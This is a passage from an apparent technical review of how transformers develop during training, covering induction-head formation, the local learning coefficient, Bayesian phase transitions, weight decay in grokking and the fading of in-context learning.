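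A larger experiment compared text from a hierarchical grammar with text from fixed n-gram tables, which determine each word from the few before it. The model trained on the grammar formed induction heads suddenly at around 6,000 steps, much as OLMo-1B does on natural text, while the model trained on the n-gram text never formed them.

Rohweder and colleagues go too far in concluding that hierarchy is absolutely necessary. Their grammar gave every document its own set of common words, so the context contained information that the model could not store in its weights. The n-gram tables were the same for the whole corpus, so using the context had no such benefit. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of repetition within a document. Aoyama and colleagues obtained induction heads from generated text with no hidden topics by making pairs repeat reliably.

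The theory proves that a good predictor must combine evidence from different parts of the context, but the two-head circuit does not follow from that. Hierarchy may well be why natural text has useful repetition, in which case hierarchy would be a common background cause and not a separate requirement.

### Constant data and a sudden change

An incentive to copy does not explain why copying appears suddenly. The mix of text is roughly the same throughout pretraining, so copying is rewarded from the first step, but the prefix-matching score stays low and then jumps. Chen and colleagues found that influential sequences are spread evenly over training. Replacing the influential sequences in steps 1,400–1,500 with ones from earlier or later worked about as well, so no special batch of text sets off the transition.

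The timing can also change while the data stay the same. Zucchet and colleagues found that plateaus were much shorter with Adam than with SGD, and Olsson and colleagues found that smeared keys made the transition happen earlier. Text statistics alone cannot explain either result.

Chen and colleagues answer that progress accumulates steadily until the model has seen enough tokens, and that influential examples shorten the wait. This describes the pattern but doesn't identify what accumulates. Catteau and colleagues are more specific. In their solvable model, a steady supply of the same data makes a tiny alignment grow exponentially. But exponential growth from near zero is the mechanism of the optimization view. The text determines C, and gradient descent turns C into a long wait followed by a jump.

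The data view is compatible with this division of labour, since repetition can be a driver without explaining the shape of the curve. It passes the removal test because induction heads did not form when pairs repeated too rarely or too unreliably. It passes the timing test because, in real pretraining, the amount of repetitive text the model saw affected when they formed.

Aoyama and colleagues' models were trained with the usual weight decay but formed no induction heads when copying helped too little in predicting the text, so weight decay is not sufficient. These language-model experiments cannot show whether it is necessary because they did not vary it.

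## The degeneracy view: stages of training measured by the local learning coefficient

The degeneracy view explains transitions by how freely a network's weights can change without changing its loss. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can give the same predictions. Its central measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower when the weights can change more freely. Researchers can compute the LLC without knowing which circuit is forming, so it could reveal a transition they weren't looking for.

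### The volume of nearby low-loss weights

If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the weights with a loss of at most ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the two lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. When ε falls to 0.00000001, the first interval becomes 100 times shorter and the second only 10 times shorter.

The LLC is the exponent, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. With many weights, the length becomes a volume:

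V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and some minima also need a logarithmic factor. λ is this theory's standard symbol for the LLC and is unrelated to the strength of weight decay. Each time ε halves, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify weights that are good enough.

A direction in which the loss grows quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. If the loss grows quadratically in all d weights, the LLC is d/2. A steeper quadratic adds the same amount, because 100w² has the same exponent as w². The LLC is therefore closer to a count of the weights that affect the loss than to a measure of how wide a minimum is.

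### Estimating the LLC with noise

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues proposed estimating the LLC from how much the loss rises when noise moves the weights:

λ̂ = nβ · [average loss of nearby weights − loss at w\*]

Here w\* is the network's current set of weights, n is the number of examples, and β controls how much the sampling favours low loss. The nearby weights come from the distribution

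p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·ℓ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²)

where ℓ is the loss and γ is the strength of a pull back towards w\*. In a degenerate region, noise can move the weights in many directions without doing harm, so the average loss rises little.

To draw samples, a copy of the network starts at w\* and repeats the step

w ← w − (s/2)·[nβ·∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + noise

with a small step size s and random noise of variance s. The gradient moves the copy towards low loss, the γ term holds it near w\* like a spring, and the noise keeps it moving. This procedure is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, ran it with 20 copies of a language model for 200 steps at each checkpoint, using nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100.

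Without the spring, the estimator gives exactly 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. The spring distorts the result. For a loss of aw², the estimate becomes

½ · nβa/(nβa + γ/2)

At the settings of Hoogland and colleagues, the estimate is 0.49 for a = 100 but only 0.15 for a = 1, although the true LLC is 1/2 in both cases, so in practice the estimate depends partly on steepness. *From Global to Local* (2025) computes exact LLCs from known theorems, which can be used to check a sampler in special cases, but no such exact values are available for a trained transformer.

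### Free energy and a sudden switch

The theory's explanation of transitions comes from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible set, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. The share of the posterior near a given minimum depends on the minimum's free energy:

F ≈ nℓ + λ log n

In this formula ℓ is the loss at the minimum, λ is its LLC and n is the number of training examples. The minimum with the lowest free energy has most of the posterior probability. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the LLC term grows only with log n. A simple, less accurate solution can therefore have most of the posterior probability when n is small, and a more complex, more accurate one can replace it as n grows.

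Suppose that solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but an LLC 20 higher. They have equal free energy when

0.01n = 20 log n

which gives n ≈ 19,800. At 10,000 examples, B's accuracy is worth 100 units of free energy but its complexity costs 184, so A is favoured. At 40,000 examples the figures are 400 and 212, and B is favoured. Near the crossing point, the odds go from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B within about 1,000 examples. Steadily growing data can thus produce a fairly sudden change.

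If two solutions have the same loss, only the local learning coefficient (LLC) distinguishes them at this level of detail. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking. The argument resembles the one from circuit efficiency, but uses degeneracy instead of the weight norm.

The Bayesian counterpart of weight decay is a prior that favours small weights. A fixed prior's contribution does not grow with n, so it affects only the lower-order terms that the formula omits, but these can still matter a great deal at a particular n. For example, if every weight has a normal prior with standard deviation 10 and B's squared weight norm is 1,600 larger than A's, the prior raises B's free energy relative to A's by 1,600/200 = 8 and moves the switch from about 19,800 examples to about 20,700.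 With a standard deviation of 1, it raises it by 800 and moves the switch to about 103,000.

Ordinary weight decay also differs from a fixed prior. It adds its penalty to the average loss, which the free energy multiplies by n, so the penalty grows as fast as the first term. Constant decay therefore corresponds to a prior that narrows as data accumulate. The formula shows that a sudden switch can happen without a preference for small weights, but not that weight decay has little effect on real training.

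### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3.4 million weights on roughly 5 billion tokens of text, in a single pass. They used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05, so the decay acted on a timescale of 20,000 steps. They estimated the LLC throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever its smoothed curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model during each stage.

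| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common phrases of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

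At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were close to the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training text. During LM2, it learned common sequences such as the pieces of "Linux" and "framework". The heads that would later form the induction circuit also started to read from and write to the same parts of the running vector, before their attention patterns showed their later roles.

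The previous-token heads developed mostly in LM3 and LM4, and the prefix-matching scores of the induction heads rose in LM4. This order differs from the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which matching emerges before previous-token attention, and supports the objection that a previous-token head is useful on its own in natural text. But the model received position information directly in its queries and keys, which makes attention to a fixed position easier to learn, so other architectures might not follow the same order.

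Four more runs with different starting weights and data order also showed stages LM1 to LM4, although three of the five runs had two stages in place of LM5. The stage boundaries still depend partly on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and whether the slope is taken against time or log time.

Dividing a change in the LLC estimate by nβ gives the change in the gap between the noisy network's loss and the ordinary network's. For LM4 in the table, this is 8.62/21.7, or about 0.40, the same as the fall in the ordinary network's loss. The noisy network therefore hardly improved during LM4. If the new ability is fragile, the rise in the LLC follows from the fall in loss, so it is weak evidence for a separate geometric cause.

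LM3 is more informative. The ordinary loss fell by 0.18, but the noisy network's loss fell by about 0.25. The model became more accurate and more robust together, and the loss curve alone could not have shown this. (These sums treat the test loss as equal to the loss in the sampler, which is only approximately true.)

### A regression transformer without weight decay

Hoogland and colleagues trained their other model without weight decay, dropout or any other explicit regularization. It was a two-layer transformer with MLP layers and 51,717 weights. Each sequence contained up to eight inputs of four numbers, with an output for each. A hidden set of four coefficients, different in every sequence, determined the outputs, apart from some noise. The model had to work out the relationship from the earlier examples and predict the next output. They trained it using Adam on 256 new sequences at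 each of 500,000 steps.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The best prediction without context, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions for unusually large inputs, collapse of weights near the output |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
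| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

In-context learning developed in LR2 with weight decay set to zero, so this ability did not require a separate penalty on large weights. The result does not settle whether induction heads require one, because solving a regression problem from examples is a different task from copying a repeated token.

The LLC fell by 12.3 in LR3 and 44.1 in LR4, while the loss barely changed. Layer normalization, which rescales the running vector to a standard size and then multiplies each component by a learned weight, may partly explain this. In the layer normalization just before the output, many of these weights went to zero, as did many of the output weights that used the same components. The model's prediction came to depend on only a few of the vector's 64 components. In LR4 this collapse spread to earlier layers, most strongly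 to the normalization before the first attention layer.

When a layer-normalization weight is zero, the next layer can't respond to variation in that component, so some of that layer's weights no longer affect the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall in the LLC, although the argument strictly requires weights of exactly zero and training only brings them close to zero. The model also became simpler in other ways, as it began to represent inputs and outputs in overlapping directions and some attention heads settled on fixed positions regardless of content.

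The collapse resembles the clean-up phase that Nanda and colleagues saw in modular addition, but it occurred without weight decay. Hoogland and colleagues call it a clear example of implicit regularization, though they do not identify the source of the regularization. The learning rate, which rose until step 250,000 and then fell, may be the source. Large, noisy steps may push a network out of solutions that small changes to the weights would ruin, and the LLC rose slightly again in LR5 as the steps got smaller. Hoogland and colleagues did not test this explanation by training with another schedule.

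### The LLC of a single attention head

The LLC of a whole model cannot show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied one attention head at a time in the same kind of two-layer language model. They let the sampler move only that head's weights.

The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then separated. Automatic clustering of the curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, the induction heads ended with low LLCs. The heads with the highest values had memorized many multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. The more multigrams such a head had memorized, the higher its LLC tended to be.

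This supports one part of the regularization view, that induction seems simpler than n-gram lookup, at least by this measure. But the results do not show induction replacing lookup. The memorizing heads were still there at the end of training, and the LLC of the whole model rose when the induction heads formed. The model appears to have added a relatively simple circuit to its existing ones, whereas a network that groks modular addition removes the memorizing circuit.

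Wang and colleagues also measured the loss on computer code instead of general text. They expected the LLCs of the induction heads to rise and those of the memorizing heads to fall, because code repeats variable names and syntax, and both changes occurred. Two induction heads with almost equal LLCs on general text had different LLCs on code, which suggested that one of them specialized in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, since removing that head did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

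They found a second circuit with the same method. Around the end of LM3, some first-layer heads lost part of what they had memorized and began to support memorizing heads in the second layer. One of those second-layer heads came to depend on them for closing nested brackets. LM3 therefore does more than prepare for induction heads, and a single dip in the LLC may combine several changes.

### A Bayesian theory of the copying head

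In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) apply Bayesian learning directly to one half of the induction circuit, the head that copies the previous token. Their one-layer, one-head model reads 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five and must output the previous token at each position. Because the task treats all positions alike, a single number, r, is enough to describe the attention pattern. It is the attention on the previous token divided by the attention on any other token.

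If attention is uniform, r = 1. The prior on the weights makes any other value costly. Up to a factor that it shares with the data term, the cost is

(1/g) · (log r)²

where g sets the prior variance of the attention weights. Putting 90% of the attention on the previous token requires r = 216, so (log r)² is about 29. Against this cost stands the benefit of fitting the training data better, which grows with the number of training sequences P.

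For small P, nearly uniform attention is the best compromise. As P grows, a second minimum develops at a high value of r. At about 300 sequences, this minimum becomes the better one, and the best attention pattern jumps to it. Physicists call this kind of jump a first-order phase transition. When Lavie and colleagues trained networks with Adam, the networks changed at close to the predicted number of sequences. With linear attention, the copying pattern developed gradually.

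Lavie and colleagues shrink the prior variances and the assumed noise in the data together, so the prior and the data have effects of the same order. They show that in this limit the model corresponds to gradient descent with weight decay, so the theory can be used to study what weight decay does.

In this model, weight decay delays the circuit, since stronger decay corresponds to a narrower prior, which raises the number of sequences needed for copying. When the prior is already very narrow, halving g roughly doubles that number. With an infinitely wide prior on the attention weights, the penalty disappears, and copying is the best pattern under the formula for any amount of data. Decay therefore creates the threshold by penalizing sharp attention, but copying is useful because of the structure of the data. Catteau and colleagues' model of specialized heads also needed more data when the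 penalty was strong.

This transition occurs between networks trained on different amounts of data, not at a moment within one run. Each network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences, unlike in single-epoch pretraining. The task also rewards previous-token copying directly, whereas in language modeling it helps only by improving predictions.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the jump is intrinsically unpredictable and gives no advance signal. Their theory doesn't establish this for a single training run, because it describes the best solution for each amount of data, not how training reaches it. Gopalani and Hu, for example, saw attention improve while the loss was still flat. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the heads that later became induction heads connected to first-layer heads thousands of steps before they performed any induction.

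### Larger models

By late 2026, researchers had applied the LLC and related measures to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model of 9 billion, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). The paper also reports that researchers had no independently identified mechanism at that scale for comparison, and no standard for how far the sampler may move the weights.

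No one had separated the estimate from Fisher information either, an older measure of how strongly small changes to the weights affect the predictions. In the one-weight calculation, the estimate is approximately nβa/γ when the spring dominates. It is then proportional to the steepness a, and Fisher information also grows with steepness, so the two might be hard to tell apart. The regression transformer is somewhat reassuring because the spring was much weaker there and standard measures of steepness detected only one of the four stage boundaries.

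According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the LLC has so far been used to follow training only in relatively small networks, with preliminary validation. Researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model. A catalogue of structures in a trained model would not show when each one formed or whether weight decay affected it.

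### Objections to the degeneracy account

The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler could then move to points with lower loss, which would make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues answer that a strong enough spring gives stable estimates throughout training, and that earlier work on small models found sensible values away from minima. They regard the reason as an open problem. Stable estimates could still reflect something other than the LLC, and a stronger spring makes them more sensitive to steepness. Wang and colleagues do not guarantee that individual values are accurate in transformers, but they think the ordering of heads by LLC is probably right.

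Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian learning in that it follows one path through weight space and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy, whereas a Bayesian learner compares all regions at once. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), small-model experiments have verified the sudden jumps for Bayesian learning, but their connection to stages in ordinary training remains a conjecture. The best evidence for a connection comes from small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Hoogland and colleagues cite work by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues in which gradient descent and Bayesian learning both switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC.

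The free-energy formula cannot yet predict when a language model will make such a switch. Given the changes in loss and LLC during LM4, it puts the switch at about 100 sequences, but the model had already seen 850,000 when that stage began. The sampler's batch size was 100, and it determined nβ. Because the LLC changed by almost exactly nβ times the change in loss, the calculation simply gives back the batch size. An explanation of the delay has to come from the dynamics of training.

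Even if every stage matched a change in the LLC, that would not show that degeneracy causes the stages. A new circuit changes which weights matter, so the LLC should change regardless of what made the circuit form. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and leave testing for a causal link to future work. Such a test would need to alter degeneracy without changing the data or the optimizer, which is difficult because all three affect the path of training. The LLC has a stronger record as a tool for detecting structure in a model. It led Wang and colleagues to a specialized head and a new circuit, which other methods then supported.

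The falls in the LLC are the hardest results for the theory to explain. In the usual Bayesian switch, the loss falls and the LLC rises, because more data justify a more complex solution. In LR3 and LR4, the LLC fell at nearly constant loss. This lowers the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution from the start. In LM3, the loss and the LLC both fell, so there was no trade-off between them for more data to change. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that such changes may arise because gradient-based training differs from Bayesian inference. Gradient descent could first reach a complicated solution that is easy to find and only later drift towards a simpler one. In the regression transformer, this drift happened without explicit weight decay.

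## Do the transitions still occur when weight decay is zero or constant?

Small transformers trained without weight decay still go through sudden transitions, and in several cases the transition is the formation of an induction circuit. These experiments all used synthetic tasks. The runs on natural text used weight decay, so the best evidence from them is how much the decay had acted by the time induction heads formed.

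### Runs without weight decay

The table arranges the main sequence-model experiments by their setting of λ.

| λ | Study | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stated | Gopalani and Hu | Sliding sums, new sequences at every step | Plateau, then a sudden drop in loss |
| 0, stated | Hoogland and colleagues, regression | New sequences at every step | In-context learning develops |
| None listed | Zucchet and colleagues | Associative recall | Two attention patterns sharpen together, suddenly |
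| None listed | Reddy | Item–label pairs | Induction circuit forms suddenly |
| None listed | Singh and colleagues | 78,400 sequences, each seen about 13 times | Induction circuit forms suddenly |
| 0.01 | Muşat and colleagues | Item–label pairs, new at every step | Induction circuit forms within 300 steps |
| 0.05 | Hoogland and colleagues, language | Natural text, one pass | Induction heads form between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
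| 0.1 | Aoyama and colleagues | Natural text, one pass | Induction heads emerge after 810 to 20,300 updates |
| On, reduced at step 4,750 | Olsson and colleagues, small models | Natural text, no repeats | Induction heads form before or just as λ falls |
| 0 and 1 | Xu | 50 bracket sequences, repeated | Generalizes in 3 of 3 runs at λ = 1 and 0 of 3 at λ = 0 |

The strongest evidence comes from the papers that report zero weight decay. Where a paper doesn't list the setting, the software's default could have been nonzero, but Reddy used plain SGD and the other two teams used Adam, and standard implementations of both apply no weight decay by default. So weight decay does not seem to be necessary for an induction circuit to form suddenly in a small model.

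Xu's bracket task is the exception, probably because a network can memorize its 50 sequences, leaving almost no error for gradient descent to correct. Singh and colleagues used 78,400 sequences, which are much harder to memorize.

Gopalani and Hu also trained models on other tasks without weight decay, and the length of the plateau depended heavily on the task. Multi-digit addition, running totals and applying a given permutation all produced a plateau followed by a drop in the loss. Copying or reversing a sequence produced only a very brief plateau. When the model had to repeat the first input at every output position, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Differences in weight decay cannot explain this variation, because weight decay was zero in all of these runs.

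The regression transformer is a weaker example of sudden change. Its in-context learning developed over 39,000 of its 500,000 training steps. At first, the model improved on early examples in a sequence while getting worse on later ones. Its use of later examples stabilized at about step 23,000, while its use of early ones kept improving throughout the run. But Hoogland and colleagues identified one of its fixed-position heads as a previous-token head, which is half of an induction circuit.

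None of this settles the question for natural text, where a language model can also store common phrases. Weight decay might matter only when the model has such an alternative.

### Sudden change without delayed generalization

The idea that sudden learning and grokking are separate things goes back at least to a 2022 analysis by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. They trained small transformers on four tasks:

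- addition modulo 113
- addition of five-digit numbers
- predicting a repeated stretch within a random sequence, which requires an induction circuit
- finding the largest number in a sequence

With plenty of data, training and test loss dropped suddenly and together on every task. When Nanda and Lieberum then restricted the data and applied weight decay, grokking occurred on every task. The amount of data had to be just above the point where the general solution becomes simpler than memorizing, about 700 examples for five-digit addition. They found these amounts by hand, repeatedly halving the range.

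They concluded, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues did later, that grokking is a sudden transition combined with limited data and regularization.

In the repeated-sequence task, a previous-token head cannot lower the loss on its own, because neighbouring tokens are unrelated. The circuit still formed under gradient descent. Nanda and Lieberum suggest that rough versions of its parts exist by chance at the start of training. For example, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens already passes on a little information about the previous one. They call this explanation speculative.

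The experiments by Nanda, Chan and colleagues separate sudden change from delayed generalization, but not from weight decay. Their main modular-addition model was trained with weight decay of λ = 1, and their later repeated-sequence runs also used it.

A reader commenting on the analysis argued directly that weight decay makes the transitions sudden. The argument uses a linear model with 101 weights that start at zero. Each of the first 100 stores the answer to one training example, and the last applies a rule that covers all of them. The model fits the data whenever each storing weight and the rule weight add up to 1.

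Under plain gradient descent, the rule weight gets a gradient 100 times as large as the others because every example contributes to it. The rule weight ends at 100/101, so the model learns the rule from the start. Adam rescales the gradients, so all the weights move at the same speed and stop at one half. The commenter argued that weight decay would then slowly move the model towards the rule, which has a smaller norm, and that sudden changes would therefore appear with AdamW but not with SGD.

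The commenter withdrew the argument in January 2023. Adam's rescaling also equalizes how strongly the gradient resists decay, so decay should not favour the rule weight. In the commenter's small-batch simulation, the rule weight was larger from early on and no late switch occurred. The prediction about SGD also fails, since Reddy, Zucchet and colleagues, and Gopalani and Hu all saw sudden drops when training with SGD.

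### How much decay had acted by the transition

For models trained on natural text, the settings at least show how far decay could have eroded a competing circuit before induction heads formed. If the gradient stopped maintaining a weight at the start of training, the fraction left after t updates would be

e^(−D), where D = λ · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_t)

and η₁ to η_t are the learning rates at each update. This overstates the erosion of a real competitor, because the gradient maintains a useful circuit for at least part of that time.

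Aoyama and colleagues used a weight decay of λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of η = 0.0005 in all their own runs, so ηλ was at most 0.00005. The learning rate rose during the first 1% of updates and then fell along a cosine curve. They do not name the optimizer, so the figures below assume that it applied decay separately from the gradient, as AdamW does. The figures also assume that the cosine curve ended at zero.

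| Run | Peak ηλ | Updates before transition | Weight removed by decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues, batch 512, context 1,024 | 0.00005 | 810 | 3% |
| Same, batch 128, context 1,024 | 0.00005 | 970 | 5% |
| Same, batch 16, context 1,024 | 0.00005 | 3,200 | 14% |
| Same, batch 16, context 256 | 0.00005 | 6,700 | 24% |
| Same, batch 16, context 64 | 0.00005 | 20,300 | 54% |
| Muşat and colleagues | 0.00001 | 300 | 0.3% |
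| Hoogland and colleagues, previous-token heads begin | 0.00005 | 6,500 | 28% |
| Same, induction heads begin | 0.00005 | 8,500 | 35% |
| Same, induction heads complete | 0.00005 | 17,000 | 57% |
| Nanda, Chan and colleagues, modular addition | 0.001 | 9,400 | 99.99% |

In the fastest run on text, decay could have removed only about 3% of a weight, or 4% without the schedule. That seems too little to determine which of two circuits prevails unless they were already almost evenly matched. Any effect through step size should also be small, since changing the weights by a few percent would normally change η/‖w‖ by a few percent.

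In the slowest run, however, decay had time to remove about half of an unmaintained weight. The wait was long partly because warm-up took 9,800 of the 20,300 updates. Small batches and short contexts also require more updates for the same amount of text, so decay acts more often before the model has trained on enough text to form the circuit.

D at the emergence points ranged from 0.035 to 0.77, a factor of 22. If induction heads could emerge only after decay had weakened a competing circuit by a fixed amount, D would have been about the same each time. Context length could explain some of the spread by changing how strong the competing circuits are, but D varied fourfold even among the three runs with a context of 1,024 tokens. Something other than decay must have set most of the timing in these runs. They don't rule out some influence from λ, because it never changed.

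A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much weight decay could have shrunk the weights in the Pythia models. According to the formula for the emergence point, their induction heads form at about 390 updates. If we assume deliberately high values, with λ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001 with no warm-up, decay alone would remove about 4% of a weight by then. It would remove about 14% by update 1,500, the end of the interval in which Chen and colleagues swapped influential training sequences.

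Weight decay was not negligible in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues. At the constant learning rate they used, a weight subject only to decay would have shrunk to 72% of its original size by the time the previous-token heads began to develop, and to 43% by the time the induction heads were complete. The timing alone therefore can't exclude decay as a contributor to the transition. The model was trained without learning-rate warm-up, so warm-up was clearly not needed.

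Comparing this model with one of the Aoyama runs gives another reason to doubt that decay controls the timing. Both had a peak ηλ of 0.00005, a context of 1,024 tokens and similar batch sizes (100 and 128 sequences). Induction heads emerged at 970 updates in one and started to form at about 8,500 in the other. The models differed in much else, including vocabulary, architecture and how the studies dated the transition, so the comparison cannot identify the cause of the ninefold gap. But the timescale of weight decay was nearly the same in both, so it does not explain the gap.

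### A case where decay does set the time

In modular arithmetic, grokking depends strongly on weight decay, as one would expect if decay drove the transition. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) varied the weight decay λ over several hundred runs, with models of 0.8 to 85 million parameters. Almost no network grokked when λ was well below about 0.016, while almost all did near λ = 0.1. Raising λ from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to grokking from 1,090 epochs to 83. At λ = 10, the attention heads became identical and training collapsed.

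The networks trained on about 4,700 pairs in batches of 512, which gives nine or ten updates per epoch, with a learning rate of 0.001. Grokking therefore took about 10,000 updates at λ = 0.1, or roughly one decay timescale, and about 800 updates at λ = 2, or roughly 1.6 timescales. A 20-fold change in λ changed D at the transition by a factor of only about 1.6, which is close to the 1/(ηλ) law that other grokking experiments follow. In the language models, by contrast, D varied 22-fold with λ fixed.

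Verma treats the weight decay threshold as specific to a given length of training, since a network with weaker decay could still grok after the run ends. The threshold also changed when other architectures replaced the attention layers. It was 0.051 for a simple feed-forward network and 0.014 for Mamba, a sequence model without attention. Verma does not claim that generalization requires decay, and cites work by Yıldırım in which a transformer with uniform attention avoids the delay without any weight decay. Verma explicitly excludes language models from the paper's scope.

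### The missing experiment on natural text

None of the studies above ran the direct test, which is to train language models that differ only in λ and record when induction heads form. Han and colleagues come closest, because they varied weight decay in language-model pretraining, but they studied plasticity, or how well a pretrained model adapts to further training. They found that stronger decay improved plasticity. They also found that decay regularizes the attention matrices, which make up induction heads, so it could plausibly affect how those heads form.

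Existing public models are of little use for this test. Aoyama and colleagues found that, among available model families, only Pythia had early enough checkpoints. OLMo's first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the transition is probably over. New runs would take little compute. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model in about six hours on one A100 graphics processor, so five values of λ with three random seeds each would take about 90 hours.

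Their setup would suit the test well because the learning rate is constant, so λ alone determines how fast decay acts, and the transition comes late enough for decay to have an effect. In a run where induction heads emerge after 810 updates, even doubling λ would barely change the weights by then, so a null result would be weak evidence about settings where the transition comes later.

This setup also allows rough estimates of the opposite predictions of the regularization and optimization views. If decay has to wear down a competitor, the wait is proportional to 1/λ. If decay only slows the circuit's growth, the wait depends on the circuit's growth rate. Suppose the circuit grows exponentially and takes 8,500 steps to reach 100 times its initial strength at λ = 0.05. Its growth rate is then ln(100)/8,500, or 0.00054 per step, after subtracting a decay rate of 0.00005. Changing λ changes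 only the decay rate, which gives the following times.

| λ | Wait if decay must erode a competitor | Wait if decay only slows growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transition | 7,800 steps |
| 0.05 | 8,500 steps | 8,500 steps |
| 0.1 | 4,250 steps | 9,400 steps |
| 0.2 | 2,125 steps | 11,700 steps |
| 0.5 | 850 steps | 50,000 steps |

The calculation assumes 100-fold growth and ignores the effect of decay on η/‖w‖, so real waits would differ from those in the last column. If an implicit bias had the same effect as decay, there would also be a late transition where the calculation gives "no transition". But the two columns move in opposite directions as λ rises, and the gap between them widens quickly.

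When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds, the emergence point typically varied by 2% to 16%. Three seeds per setting would therefore be enough to detect a halving of the wait. Detecting the 10% delay that the last column gives for a doubling of λ would take many more seeds or a larger change in λ.

The apparent timing of the transition also depends on the measure. In the Aoyama runs, the prefix-matching score rose shortly before the model became accurate at completing repeated pairs, because accuracy improves only once the right token is the top prediction. A change in λ that affected only accuracy could therefore be mistaken for a shift in the circuit itself. Measuring both would avoid this.

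If the transition moved with λ, the control run with a matched η/‖w‖ would show whether step size was responsible. It would also be useful to apply decay only before the transition or only after it starts. Verma cites Ali, who found a critical period for applying decay on tasks that combine several skills, but not on modular arithmetic. An induction circuit also combines separate parts, so a sweep over only constant values of λ could miss a similar effect.

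## Do circuits compete later in training, and does weight decay decide the outcome?

In some small transformers, in-context learning forms without weight decay and then fades, but a small penalty on the weights prevents the fading. Weight decay can therefore affect which circuit a model ends up using, even if it played no part in forming that circuit. The clearest cases come from tasks that a model can solve either by looking up the answer in the context or by memorizing it.

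### In-context learning that appears and then fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the handwritten-character experiments of Chan and colleagues with much longer training. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could always either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. The test for copying assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

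They trained a 12-layer transformer using Adam, with no regularization by default. Accuracy on the copying test rose and then slowly fell during runs of up to 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so they could not have seen the decline in this setting.

No sequence was likely to appear twice, because there were about 10²⁷ possible ones. But the sequences used only 32,000 images, and the model had to classify each image about 50,000 times over a full run. Memorizing the images' labels therefore remained useful, even in single-epoch training.

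Singh and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared weights to the loss (L2 regularization). As they made this penalty stronger, in-context learning declined more slowly, and at some strengths it did not decline during training. Above a strength of about 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but the model did not learn to recall labels either, so the penalty was probably too strong. Because the penalty was part of the loss, these strengths are not comparable with AdamW's λ.

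They conclude from the effect of weight decay that copying needs a smaller weight norm than memorizing, as the circuit-efficiency account predicts. A further experiment suggests a more specific reason for that effect. Decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent the decline in copying, but decay on the MLP layers, or on the network that processed the images, reduced it. Earlier work had found that MLP layers store much of what a model memorizes, so decay may have preserved copying by making the labels harder to store, regardless of each circuit's total norm.

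Wider models had a higher peak and a slower decline. To test whether extra width makes copying easier, Singh and colleagues also trained models on data that only one strategy could solve. Width consistently helped memorizing but not copying. They take this as evidence that the two circuits compete for space in the running vector and that a wider model has more room for both.

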